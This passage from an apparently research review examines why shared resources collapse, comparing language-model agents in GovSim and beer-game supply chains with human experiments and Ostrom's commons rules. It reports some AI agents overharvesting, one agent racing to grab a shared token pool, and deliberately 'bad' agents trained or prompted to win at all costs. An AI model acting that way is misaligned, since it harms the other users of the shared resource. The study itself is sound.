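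Under this arrangement, the agents only have to see whether the lake is full, not remember who overfished. In *The Tragedy of the Commons?* (1993), Prajit Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram showed that overuse is not inevitable even when strategies depend only on the current stock. Some equilibria in their models leave the stock larger than an efficient plan would, which is wasteful because the resource is underused.

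### What self-interested learners do

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) tested whether simple learning programs find such an arrangement in GovSim's fishery. Each program uses Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of every possible catch at every stock level. The program tries different catches, some at random, and adjusts its estimates based on the results. Each program could request between 0 and 50 tons and trained for a million steps with a discount factor of 0.9. Although the lake was reset every 12 months, the programs learned as if the game had no last round.

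When each program learned from its own catch, the lake collapsed in month 1. This happened in groups of 5, 10, 100 and 200 programs, with the lake's capacity scaled to 20 tons per program, and it happened whether the programs chose at random 10%, 30% or 50% of the time during training.

Selfishness alone does not explain this result, because a sustainable equilibrium existed and the programs failed to find it. Their discount factor of 0.9 is above the 5/6 that restraint requires. If five agents each take 10 tons a month, each agent's catch is worth 100 discounted tons. An agent that instead requested the maximum of 50 would leave 10 tons in the lake, which would grow to 20, and its share the next month would bring its total to only about 54. Q-learning treats the other agents as a fixed part of the environment, although they are all learning too. While the others overfish, a program that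 leaves fish in the lake gets little in return and has no way to learn that joint restraint would bring larger catches over time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried programs that learned from the group's average catch, and a new method called Kant-Q. A Kant-Q agent learns only when every agent has made the same choice, so it finds out what would happen if everybody acted as it does, which is a numerical version of the universalization idea. The table gives months survived and tons caught per agent.

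| What the programs learn from | 5 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Own catch | 1.0 months, 20 tons | 1.0 months, 20 tons |
| Group's average catch, 10% random choices | 12.0 months, 113 tons | 1.0 months, 20 tons |
| Kant-Q, random choices made separately | 5.4 months, 50 tons | 1.0 months, 20 tons |
| Kant-Q, same random choices for all | 12.0 months, 120 tons | 12.0 months, 120 tons |

The perfect scores in the last row depend on favorable training. All the agents use the same sequence of random choices, so no agent takes more than another during training. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a Kant-Q agent neither detects nor punishes another agent that cheats.

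The benchmark in the first row shows that a collapse in month 1 is not peculiar to language models. But different behavior can produce the same score. The five selfish programs each requested 48 tons from a full lake, and the random hand-out reduced their average catch to 20 tons. They had learned to request more than an equal share, while Llama-2-70B's agents had asked for equal shares of the whole lake. This difference is visible in the requests but not in survival times or average catches.

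### People in a 1,000-step game

Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, ran a much longer game, but only with people. They first compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a shared orchard of six trees that could hold up to 64 apples. Apples grew back faster or slower depending on how many remained on the tree, and a tree disappeared for good when someone took its last apple. A program that harvested without restraint played alongside each group. One to three times per game, the experimenters also removed apples at random, with each apple having a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being removed.

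The people usually finished with apples left, whether or not they could talk. The GPT-4 groups tended to strip the orchard, although talking helped them. Both kinds of group collected apples at similar rates, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the people lasted longer because they avoided taking the last apple from a tree.

The experimenters then made the game four times as long, at 1,000 steps, and slowed the regrowth of the apples. A step is a single move in the orchard, so 1,000 steps are not comparable to 1,000 GovSim months. People still kept the orchard going. About a quarter of the apples and 60% of the trees remained, whether or not the group could talk. Lost trees never return, so the damage was permanent, and some of it probably came from the unrestrained program.

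Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the long game because its groups had consistently exhausted the orchard before step 250. Leaving it out was a reasonable way to save money if the agents would have behaved the same way in the longer run. An orchard with no trees left at step 250 would still have none at step 1,000, and slower regrowth would not have helped agents that kept harvesting at the same pace.

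But without the missing runs, we don't know whether the agents would have kept that pace. They might have noticed that apples were scarcer and taken fewer, or hurried to take them before the others did. Conversation might also have mattered more in a longer game. GPT-4 groups that could talk had coped well with several intermediate levels of disruption in the short game, so they were the best candidates for a longer one.

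The long game also changed both the run length and the regrowth rate, so even the results for people do not show the effect of either alone. Separating the two effects would require people and models to play both short and long games, each with fast and slow regrowth. If the model groups failed early again, the step at which they failed would still show whether slower regrowth had changed how much they took.

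## What does delayed feedback do?

Slow regrowth gives users more time to cut back, but they can use that time only if they notice the decline. The decline is easy to notice in GovSim because the program gives every agent the true number of tons in the lake before each harvest, the remaining fish finish breeding before the next harvest, and the lake's capacity stays at 100 tons.

Outside such a simulation, the effects of a harvest can stay hidden for longer. Users may have only an old count of the stock, because surveys take time and this year's catch limit rests on last year's figure. New growth may not add to the stock straight away, because young fish have to mature before anyone can catch them, and new grass has to spread before it can feed a herd. Heavy use may also damage something that changes slowly and supports the stock, such as the storage capacity of the energy reserve. (Gupta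 and colleagues' agents don't know how their actions turn into payoffs, but what they lack is a rule and not a timely signal.)

### An old count

Suppose the fishermen always take the sustainable share of the latest count they have, which is half at g = 2. The lake is full until a disease kills 40 tons of fish, leaving 60. The table compares a group that has the current count with one whose count is one round old.

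| Growth factor and count | Stock, round 1 | Catch | Stock, round 2 | Catch | Stock, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2, current | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| g = 2, one round old | 60 | 50 | 20 | 20 (all that remains) | 0 |
| g = 1.05, current | 60 | 2.9 | 60 | 2.9 | 60 |
| g = 1.05, one round old | 60 | 4.8 | 58.0 | 2.9 | 57.9 |

The GovSim fishermen rely on an old count of 100 tons and take half of that, 50 tons, from a lake that now holds 60. The remaining 10 tons double to 20. The fishermen's next count is the outdated 60, so they try to take 30 tons and empty the lake. In the slow-growing lake, the same delay causes a loss of about two tons, and the stock settles near 58.

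The growth law explains the difference. When the count is one round old, the rule gives

next stock = g × current stock − (g − 1) × previous stock

so each change in the stock is g − 1 times the change before it. At g = 1.05, a loss of 40 tons leads to a further loss of 2 tons, then 0.1, and the decline soon stops. At g = 2 the multiplier is 1, and the lake loses the same amount every round until it is empty. Even a 2-ton shock would start a decline of 2 tons a month. After 12 months the lake would still hold 74 tons, so the group would pass GovSim's test.

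Older counts do more damage. If the count is d rounds old, the lake in this example settles at

(60 − 100d(g − 1)) / (1 − d(g − 1))

tons, as long as d(g − 1) is below 0.6. At 0.6 or above, the lake runs out. The next table gives the number of tons left in the end.

| Growth factor g | Current count | 1 round old | 5 rounds old | 10 rounds old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
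| 1.2 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 60 | 56 | 20 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 60 | 58 | 47 | 20 |

A ten-round delay at g = 1.05 does the same damage as a one-round delay at g = 1.5. For a slow-growing stock, d(g − 1) is nearly the delay d divided by the growth time 1/ln(g), so the effect of a delay depends on its length relative to the growth time. An old count does less damage in the slow-growing lake because the rule takes less than 5% of the fish each round.

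A group can also correct for an old count if it remembers its catches since then. In round 2 at g = 2, the fishermen know that the lake held 60 tons a round ago and that they have caught 50 since. They could work out that 10 tons were left, that these have doubled to 20, and that they should take only 10. The lake would then hold steady at 20.

### Late growth and hidden damage

Delayed growth makes overfishing look milder than it is. Suppose each fish left after a harvest still produces one young fish, but the young join the stock a month later than in GovSim. The lake starts in balance, and then the group raises its catch from 50 tons a month to 55.

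| Start of month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim's lake (tons) | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Young fish arrive a month later | 100 | 95 | 85 | 70 | 45 |

After one month, the stock in the lagged lake has fallen by only 5 tons, because the young fish that have just arrived were produced before the overfishing. The group gets an extra month of full catches, but the visible stock is a poor predictor of how many fish will arrive next.

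Damage to capacity can make a safe harvest excessive without any change in behavior. If the capacity of a full GovSim lake falls from 100 tons to 98, the sustainable yield falls from 50 tons to 49. A group that keeps taking 50 tons a month empties the lake in the sixth month, even if capacity falls no further. The first month's loss is 2 tons, which a group could easily dismiss.

### Managers with no rivals

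To separate failed reasoning from failed cooperation, Erling Moxnes, a researcher in Bergen, gave one person the whole resource.

In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), Moxnes had 83 people, most from Norway's fisheries sector, each manage their own copy of a simulated fish stock. Each had exclusive rights to the stock, which had never been fished. On average they built 60% too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. Starting with an unfished stock may have encouraged the overbuilding, because a fleet built to match the good early catches is too large once the surplus fish are gone.

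In a second experiment, reported in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes asked 48 people to set reindeer quotas for a district in northern Norway over 12 years. Earlier herds had overgrazed the lichen that reindeer eat, so the best policy was to cut the herd sharply and let the lichen recover. Nobody did this in the first two years, and all 48 erred towards overuse. In present value, they earned an average of 29% of the maximum possible income, and half of them earned less than 10% of it.

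Moxnes also gave half of the participants exact figures for how much lichen regrows at each stock level. They earned 43% of the best possible income, compared with about 15% for the rest. A description of how the lichen system works had no significant effect. Similarly, in GovSim, explicit numbers helped agents more than abstract advice.

Most people seem to have reasoned as if each herd size corresponded to a fixed amount of lichen, so that a slightly smaller herd would bring slightly more lichen. But a depleted pasture regrows so little that even a smaller herd can eat more than the new growth, and the lichen keeps shrinking. GovSim's fishermen would make the same mistake if they overfished once and then went back to 50 tons a month. The people who did better roughly followed the rule of cutting the quota when the lichen declined, but with a lag of about a year and a half, which added another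 delay to an already slow system. Moxnes's later article *Challenges for sustainability* (2023) calls this habit "wait and see" and links it to overinvestment and depletion. It also describes a laboratory experiment in which expert advice to act early counteracted it.

None of these managers had to share what they saved, so mistrust cannot explain their overuse. Impatience does not explain the reindeer result well either, because the best possible income was also calculated as a present value, which gives later income less weight. People may have hesitated to impose drastic cuts on herders. One of Moxnes's treatments was meant to discourage such concerns, and it had no significant direct effect, though it may have helped some people who were doing badly.

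The results do not show that groups fail for the same reason, since a group can misread its stock and mistrust its members at the same time. They also do not measure the effect of delay by itself, because the reindeer experiment changed the information people had but not how fast lichen grows. GovSim's test of choices made in isolation uses similar logic but involves no delay.

### Forgetting what is already on its way

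Sterman, in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), studied a delay that was clearly visible to participants. Each of 49 people, including MIT students, economists and several company presidents, ran a simulated industry that makes capital equipment, such as machinery. The industry needed equipment of its own to raise production, and this equipment arrived only after a construction delay. Early in the game, outside orders rose from 450 units a period to 500 and stayed there. The screen displayed everything, including the equipment still on its way, except future outside orders.

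The best response restored balance within five periods, but only four of the 49 people restored it at all during the 36-period game. The score was the average gap between capacity and the production needed, and people's average score was 31 times the best possible score. In a typical game, total demand rose by 10% and the player expanded capacity from 500 units to more than 1,600. The task was difficult partly because the industry's orders for its own equipment added to the demand it had to meet.

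Sterman then fitted a simple rule to people's orders, in which they replaced what wore out, tried to close the gap between their actual and desired capacity, and made some allowance for equipment already on order. That allowance was statistically significant in only 22 of the 49 games. Someone who makes no allowance sees a shortage, orders enough to fix it, sees the same shortage next period because nothing has arrived, and orders again.

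Suppose a shop is 4 units short, an order takes four days to arrive, and the shop tries to close the whole gap every day. If it counts everything already on order toward the gap, it orders 4 units once. If it counts nothing on order, it orders 4 units on each of four days, 16 in total. If it counts 34% of the goods on order, it orders about 9.5 units in total. Sterman estimated that people in a different exercise, the beer game, counted 34% on average.

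### Language models in the beer game

The beer game is a supply-chain exercise with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each firm orders from the next one up the chain, and both orders and shipments take time to arrive. Firms pay for goods they store and pay more for goods they owe. Sterman's study of the game, *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), became the standard account of the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand turn into large swings in orders at the factory. Later experimenters told players exactly how likely each level of demand was, and the swings remained.

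Language models produce these swings too. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, found that orders became more variable up the chain with all five models they tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Qwen-2.5-72B), and attributed this to the models overestimating demand. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found the same effect with DeepSeek and GPT models that knew the probabilities of demand, as the human players had. The variance of orders rose by about 80% in the DeepSeek chains and 74% in the GPT chains. Using reasoning models for all four firms lowered costs and made orders steadier overall, but hardly changed those percentages.

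Models' average performance has improved quickly. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with teams drawn from more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Earlier models had about twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, had costs 77% lower.

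Delays increase the variation between runs, which these averages don't show. Long and colleagues ran the same game 30 times with the same demand. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders differed little between runs, but orders differed more at firms further up the chain and as the weeks passed. An unusual order in one week changes the stock and deliveries of later weeks, and the model then responds to those changes. The differences persisted even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week.

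Taking the most common of 10 or 100 answers to each question did not steady the orders. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable rule for ordering, overreact to shortages and neglect goods already ordered but not yet delivered. Training Qwen-3 4B on simulated supply chains cut its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and its highest cost from 2,847 to 1,353. The extreme orders remained when each firm instead had its own model, trained only on that firm's costs.

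The most direct measurement of how models treat a delay comes from *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, November 2026). The paper uses a beer game in which orders took four days to reach most firms and a typhoon might close the port that supplied the chain. It estimates how much agents cut their orders in response to goods on the way, compared with goods in stock. A firm that counts both equally scores 100%. The table also gives each chain's cost compared with a simple ordering formula in normal weather, and the cost that an advance warning of the typhoon added.

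| Model | Share of goods on order that agents counted | Extra cost in normal weather | Cost added by the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 4% | 17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 16% | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 44% | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% at most | 77% | 169.4 |

Sterman found that people counted 34% of the goods on order, and three of the four models counted more. Sonnet counted less, and at two of its four firms it ordered more when more was already coming. Without a typhoon, none of the four showed the bullwhip effect on average, a clear change from the models of 2025. But all four ran at low reasoning effort, and results from only four models at most suggest a link between counting goods on order and keeping costs down. Opus counted about as much as Sol but lost more than twice as much from the warning, mainly because it stocked up too heavily. The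 added costs for Terra and Sol were also small enough that they could be due to chance.

The early warning therefore did not help these agents, although the formula did slightly better with it when it added modest extra stock at the importer. Sonnet's wholesaler ordered so much that it used up the importer's stock while the port was closed, and the importer's backlog tripled. A warning that a shared lake is running low might set off a similar rush.

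Giving agents more information about the other firms has had mixed effects. It reduced the swings in Jiang and colleagues' chains and in most of Zhao and colleagues'. Long and colleagues found that data on current customer demand helped every model they tested, but that data on stock and goods on order often made the swings worse. An agent may therefore have the numbers it needs to correct for a delay and still not make a better decision.

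### From deliveries to fish

The beer game and a delayed fish count require the same kind of correction. A firm in the beer game has to count goods on order as part of its stock, and a fishing group has to subtract catches that the count does not yet include. A model that neglects goods on order might also neglect its own recent catches, but its behavior in one task is not enough to infer its behavior in the other.

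Mistakes are much more dangerous in a fast-growing commons. In round 2 of the GovSim lake, for example, the count is 60 tons, the fishermen have caught 50 since, and the remaining 10 have grown to 20. If the fishermen allowed fully for regrowth but counted only 80% of their catch, they would estimate that 20 tons were left after the last harvest and had grown to 40. They would then take half of 40, which is every fish in the lake. If they counted 90%, they would still take 15 tons and leave only 5. At g = 1.05, counting 80% would make the catch only about 0.05 tons too large. A supply chain falls between these cases, because a firm that orders too much pays for storage but can sell the surplus later. Joo and colleagues' factory also had unlimited capacity, so no amount of ordering could destroy the source.

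The beer game's delays are also fixed, and players usually know them. Zhao and colleagues had five models restock a single warehouse with random delivery times. GPT-4o had the highest costs of the five, although its costs were among the lowest in the beer game. The researchers suggest that models cope worse with uncertainty about timing than with uncertainty about quantity. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the result is only weak evidence about a commons with unpredictable regrowth. *The agents, they just want to talk* adds an anecdote from an informal trial in September 2026, in which snats gave five GPT-5.6 agents a shared pool of tokens that refilled at times unknown to them, and the first agent to notice the pool raced to claim it.

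GovSim and the energy study both keep the timing of information the same in every condition, so neither can show how language models respond to delayed resource counts in a commons. A direct test could rerun GovSim but show agents last month's fish count and include an unannounced loss of fish, at g = 2 and at a slower growth rate. It would also need runs in which one agent fishes alone, to rule out mistrust between agents as an explanation.

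## How long have people taken to build rules for a commons?

A group that notices its stock shrinking still has to agree on who will cut back, by how much, and what happens to anyone who doesn't. Laboratory groups have done this in under an hour, while users of real fisheries and water basins have taken years or decades.

### Ostrom's eight principles

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for more than a century. Their rules differed widely, but she found eight features they had in common, which she called design principles.

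| Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits on when, where and how much people take suit the resource and the work of maintaining it |
| Collective choice | Most people who live under the rules can help change them |
| Monitoring | The users, or guards who answer to them, watch the resource and one another |
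| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offenses |
| Conflict resolution | Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply |
| Right to organize | The government does not challenge the users' right to make rules |
| Nested layers | In large systems, small groups run local matters within larger bodies |

Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that a commons needs all eight.

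A group can draw up a membership list at its first meeting, but fitting rules to local conditions takes longer, because users have to try a rule to learn what goes wrong with it. Ostrom thought it almost impossible to get the working rules right on the first try, or even after several. A procedure for changing the rules therefore becomes more useful as users gain experience with them. Even neighboring parts of Spain ended up with quite different irrigation systems. Alicante had a dam that stored water, so its farmers could buy water by the hour at a weekly auction. Valencia had no storage, and each farmer took what he could use when his turn came.

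Graduated sanctions require a memory of past offenses. Ostrom, drawing on research by Margaret McKean, describes Japanese mountain villages where guards settled minor offenses by taking cash and sake from the offender, while the worst offenders risked banishment. Villagers also learned when to be lenient. A guard in Hirano once caught thirty people, including some heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day. They believed the headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables, and the village let them pay with a donation to the school.

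Small penalties can work if monitoring is reliable. In Li and colleagues' formula, cheating leaves a person worse off on average when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the fine, exceeds the extra gain. A fisherman who takes 20 tons instead of 10 gains 10 tons. Any fine above that deters him if the others always catch him, but the fine has to exceed 50 tons if they catch him one time in five.

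But somebody has to do the watching. Li and colleagues also describe a game by Franz Weissing and Ostrom in which one farmer can steal water during his turn and the next farmer can pay a cost to watch him. Neither has a fixed best choice, so each acts unpredictably. From the payoffs, the share of turns with theft works out as

theft rate = cost of watching / (chance that watching catches a thief × reward for catching one)

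If watching costs 1, has a 50% chance of catching a theft and earns a reward of 10 for each catch, the farmer steals in 20% of turns. Doubling the fine halves how often the second farmer watches but leaves theft at 20%, because the fine isn't in the formula for theft. Halving the cost of watching halves the theft. Users therefore gain a lot from rules that make cheating easy to see.

### A decade of trial and error in Alanya

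The fishermen of Alanya, Turkey, took more than a decade to find a rule of this kind. In the early 1970s, about 100 of them were competing for the best sites, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative then began experimenting with ways to share the sites, as Ostrom recounts in *Reflections on the commons*.

Under the rules they arrived at, the fishermen list the usable sites each September and draw lots for them. The sites are spaced so that no net blocks the fish from the next one. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, then one site west every day until May, which gives everyone an equal chance at the migrating fish. A fisherman who goes to a good site out of turn will find its rightful user already there, so monitoring takes almost no effort.

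According to the case file in the SES Library, an online collection at Arizona State University, the conflict dates back to 1960 and took 15 years to overcome. If the fishermen tested one new arrangement per season, they had time for only 10 to 15 trials.

Those trials ended a fight over fishing sites. The rules don't limit the total catch or the number of boats, and Ostrom rated Alanya's arrangement as fragile because too many newcomers could still ruin the fishery. Alanya is therefore an example of how long people can take to organize access to fish rather than to stop overfishing.

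Time alone did not produce rules at Bodrum, on the Turkish coast. A fishing cooperative there tried during the 1970s to settle conflicts between small boats, trawlers and new arrivals, but by 1983 it no longer existed, and six groups with different interests were competing for the same fish.

### Decades of lawsuits in California

The groundwater basins under Los Angeles are a better test, because their users had to take less. When pumpers remove more water than flows in, the water level falls, and near the coast seawater can enter and ruin the basin. California law made this worse because pumpers established a right to water by using it continuously, so lawyers advised them to pump what they needed and defend their claims later.

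The table gives Ostrom's dates for three basins. The limits for West and Central Basin are interim agreements, which courts made final in 1961 and 1965 respectively.

| Basin | Overuse began | Lawsuit | Users agreed on a limit | Years from overuse to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond | 1913 | 1937 | 1944 | 31 |
| West | 1920 | 1945 | 1954 | 34 |
| Central | 1942 | 1962 | 1962 | 20 |

Much of the delay came from finding out how much water there was. In the Raymond Basin, a state agency took until 1943 to report that users were pumping 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could replace only 21,900. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot.) Once they had those figures, the users took less than six months to draft an agreement under which everyone cut back by the same proportion, and 30 of the 32 parties signed it.

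West Basin had about 500 parties, and nobody wanted to cut back alone, so the interim agreement became binding on its signers only once holders of 80% of the water rights had joined. The city of Hawthorne refused to join and pumped more. The others kept to their limits anyway, and in 1961 the court imposed a limit on Hawthorne.

Even then, users kept the right to pump about 64,000 acre-feet a year from a basin with an estimated natural safe yield of 30,000. They made up part of the difference by importing water and adding fresh water to the ground, and a tax on pumping covered some of the cost. Fishermen in GovSim have no outside supply of fish, so a limit of twice the sustainable yield would not prevent collapse.

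Central Basin's users had watched their neighbors, and they hired engineers and discussed the terms of a settlement before going to court. A judge approved their interim agreement ten months after the lawsuit began. A group that can copy a working rule may need much less time than one that has to invent one.

### How long rules have lasted

By about 1990, the Raymond Basin agreement had been in force for 45 years. Some of Ostrom's other cases are far older, but their dates give little indication of how long the rules took to form.

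On May 29, 1435, 84 irrigators met at a monastery in Valencia to approve written rules for sharing canal water. Many of those rules were already customary, and some dated from before 1238, when Valencia was still under Muslim rule. In the Swiss village of Törbel, documents on land use survive from 1224. In 1483 the villagers founded an association to regulate their pastures and forests, and a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. The anthropologist Robert Netting found that rule still in force in the twentieth century.

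These records show that the rules lasted about 500 years, but not how long the villagers took to work them out. Ostrom wrote that the origins of these systems are "lost in time".

Long-lived cases such as Törbel, with its 500 years, are also little help in estimating how many groups make rules in time. Ostrom drew her principles from the survivors, so the survivors were bound to fit them. She then checked the principles against other cases, and none of the failures had more than three of the eight. One was the Mojave area, inland from Los Angeles, where pumpers also went to court and set up a water district but kept overusing their basins. This comparison makes the principles more credible, but even the failures had to last long enough for a researcher to describe them. A village that stripped its pasture within a few years probably left no written rules.

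### Rules within an hour

Laboratory groups start with no rules of their own, and researchers can see the failures as well as the successes. Ostrom's published Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, gives the basic result that anonymous people who cannot talk to one another take too much. When they can talk, they take less and earn more as a group, even though nothing forces them to keep their promises.

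Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people keep agreements about a shared resource when there are no penalties for breaking them. Each participant divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, which paid less per token the more the group put in. Some groups could talk once, some could talk repeatedly, some could not talk but could pay to fine one another, and some could talk once and then use fines.

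Talking raised the groups' earnings, especially when they could talk repeatedly. Fines alone reduced overuse somewhat, but participants spent so much on fining one another that they lost the gains. The groups that did best talked first and then adopted their own system of fines, which brought their earnings close to the maximum.

In that experiment, the resource started afresh each round, so a group could waste several rounds without losing anything later. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen and colleagues, 2010), more than 400 students worked in groups to collect tokens on a screen while new tokens grew back in real time. Participants made many decisions in each four-minute period. By contrast with the earlier experiment, a group that cleared the screen early had little left to regrow.

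Talking had a strong and lasting benefit in this setting, while fines had none. In *Science paper*, a short post about the study, Janssen (2010) added that the researchers were not sure why talking worked. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a similar result from another experiment, in which fines did not increase cooperation or yield, whether or not participants could talk, and talking worked significantly better.

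These results seem to conflict with Ostrom's evidence from long-lived communities, all of which used sanctions. One possible reason is that sanctions maintain trust as well as deter cheating. In Ostrom's account, people keep to a rule as long as they believe that most others do, and catching and fining an occasional cheat reassures them. Members of a laboratory group can see on a screen how the resource is doing, so they have less need of guards to maintain trust. They are also together for just an hour or so, which leaves little time for a reputation to matter.

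Laboratory experiments also provide much of what field users had to build. The experimenter decides who belongs to the group, so no newcomers arrive. The instructions explain how the resource works, which took the Raymond Basin users six years and a state investigation to establish. A program records every harvest and collects every fine without dispute, and nobody outside the group challenges the group's right to make an agreement. The participants therefore mainly have to agree on a harvest and keep to it. The hour they need is a fair estimate of how long that takes, but it leaves out most of the work that occupied the Californians for decades.

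### The race between rules and depletion

A rule comes in time only if the group agrees on it before the stock collapses. The collapse times for capped growth allow a rough comparison, if one round is a year and users take 10% too much. The stock then lasts 3.5 years at a growth factor of 2, about 13 years at 1.2 and 49 years at 1.05. Alanya's fishermen needed roughly 12 years to agree, which would be far too late at 2 and barely in time at 1.2. West Basin took 34 years, which would be soon enough only at 1.05 of these three. If users took 50% too much, even the stock with a growth factor of 1.05 would be gone in 23 years.

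This comparison treats the harvest as fixed until the rule arrives, but some mathematical models let users' behavior change along with the resource.

In a 2016 paper on what they called an oscillating tragedy of the commons, Joshua Weitz and colleagues let x be the share of users who hold back and n the state of the environment, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich). The environment changes at the rate

ε × n(1 − n) × (θx − (1 − x))

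where θ is how much good restrained users do compared with the damage that others cause, and ε is the speed of the environment relative to that of behavior. The environment improves when x is above 1/(1 + θ), so at θ = 2 more than a third of the users must hold back. Users meanwhile switch to whichever behavior earns more, and the payoffs depend on n.

If greed benefits users when the resource is plentiful and restraint benefits them when it is depleted, they can fall into a cycle in which they overharvest until the resource is poor, hold back until it recovers, and then overharvest again. Weitz and colleagues found that avoiding the tragedy of the commons requires a reward for restraint when the resource is depleted, even if others are greedy. GovSim provides no such reward.

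In this model, ε changes the timing and shape of the cycles but not whether they die out. Andrew Tilman, Joshua Plotkin and Erol Akçay (2020) extended the approach to resources that grow back by themselves, and there the relative speed can decide the outcome. Let a measure how strongly users follow one another's changes in behavior, and d how strongly the stock returns to balance after a disturbance. As long as scarcity makes restraint pay well enough, small swings die out if

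ε × d > a

With a = 0.2 and d = 0.5, ε has to be above 0.4. If the stock responds more slowly, users who copy one another will nearly all hold back at once, wait for it to recover, and then nearly all overharvest.

So quick reactions are not always safe. A group that changes its behavior too slowly loses the stock, but one that follows every change in payoffs may keep swinging between restraint and overuse. A lasting rule could prevent these swings by keeping the limit in place after the resource recovers. These models contain no such rules, since users only choose between existing behaviors. They also lack a threshold like GovSim's 5 tons, below which the stock could not recover.

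### Rules that spread because other groups die

*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* adds rules to a simulation of this kind, though its agents can't think or negotiate and don't invent the rules themselves. The run begins with 500 agents in ten clusters on a grid. Each agent harvests either with restraint or as fast as it can. It also has settings for three of Ostrom's principles, which determine whom it drives off its territory, who may share its resource, and whether it monitors those who do. Offspring inherit these traits with occasional random changes, and agents sometimes copy a larger neighbor.

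When resources were local, the population's total mass peaked at about step 25, and by step 100 only 40% of it remained. Agents that overharvested had ruined their surroundings and died. Restrained agents that could keep others out survived, then spread into the empty land as the resource returned. By about step 300, restraint was the dominant strategy, and by about step 500 most agents had the same combination of rules. They shared with their own group, kept outsiders away and monitored one another.

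Restraint spread even though it usually put individuals at a disadvantage within their group. In the first half of the run, competition between individuals favored it in only 12% of intervals, while competition between groups favored it in 96%. An observer arriving at step 1,000 would see well-governed groups almost everywhere and little sign of the many that had failed, as a historian might in Törbel.

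A single global resource removes this advantage, because a restrained group runs out of it at the same time as a greedy one. Selection then worked mostly against restraint at both levels, and every population died out. GovSim's five fishermen also share a single lake, so if it collapses, no neighboring group survives with a better rule for them to copy.

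## Can language-model agents build rules before the stock is gone?

Language-model agents can debate and vote within a single round, so they don't need the decades that West Basin's water users spent in court. But they may have very few harvests to find a rule that works, and a GovSim group that empties its lake in month 1 never meets to discuss one.

Four studies give agents some way to make or enforce rules. The table orders them by how much of the institution the experimenter supplies, from most to least.

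| Study | Experimenter supplies | Agents supply | First rule applies | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* | Norms, reporting system, penalty | Any agreement on catches | Before the first harvest | 15 rounds |
| *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* | Candidates and elections | Policies, which are only advice | Before the first harvest | 6 cycles |
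| Gupta and colleagues | Voting procedure, fines | Wording of the norm | After the first harvest | 50 rounds |
| *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* | Majority vote, list of powers | Laws, including penalties | After the first harvest | 12 rounds |

A group that is given rules can use them while the lake is full, but its success is weak evidence that agents can build institutions. Groups that make their own rules are a better test of this, but they start using rules later.

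### Ready-made norms

The prompt in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* lists norms adapted from a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Agents can report one another for breaking these norms, and an agent that loses its case must leave the fishery permanently. The first round is for talking only, so the norms and the reporting process are in place before any agent catches fish.

The norms promote sustainable fishing but don't specify how many fish that allows. The lake holds 3,000 fish, and the stock grows logistically with r = 0.3, so the maximum sustainable yield is 225 fish a round. Each agent may catch up to 100 a round. The table shows what would happen if every agent caught that many.

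| Agents | Total catch per round | Sustainable catch per agent | Harvest in which the lake collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 56 | 13th |
| 8 | 800 | 28 | 5th |
| 12 | 1,200 | 19 | 3rd |
| 16 | 1,600 | 14 | 2nd |
| 20 | 2,000 | 11 | 2nd |

The catch limit alone rules out a GovSim-style collapse in one round, because even 20 agents taking as much as allowed would leave a third of the fish after the first harvest. The opening conversation should help large groups most, since they would otherwise have only one harvest to learn from. But every run included that conversation, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

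The fishery results cover which agents were removed, not how long the fish lasted. Half the agents in each group were "bad". In some runs, these were models trained on bad advice and insecure code. In others, the prompt told them to win at all costs. The researchers compared several ways of handling reports, using a score on which 1 means no better than removing agents at random.

| How the system handles reports | Bad agents from training | Bad agents told to win |
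|---|---|---|
| Removes everyone reported | 3.14 | 0.81 |
| Removes an agent if a small model confirms the report | 3.76 | 1.24 |
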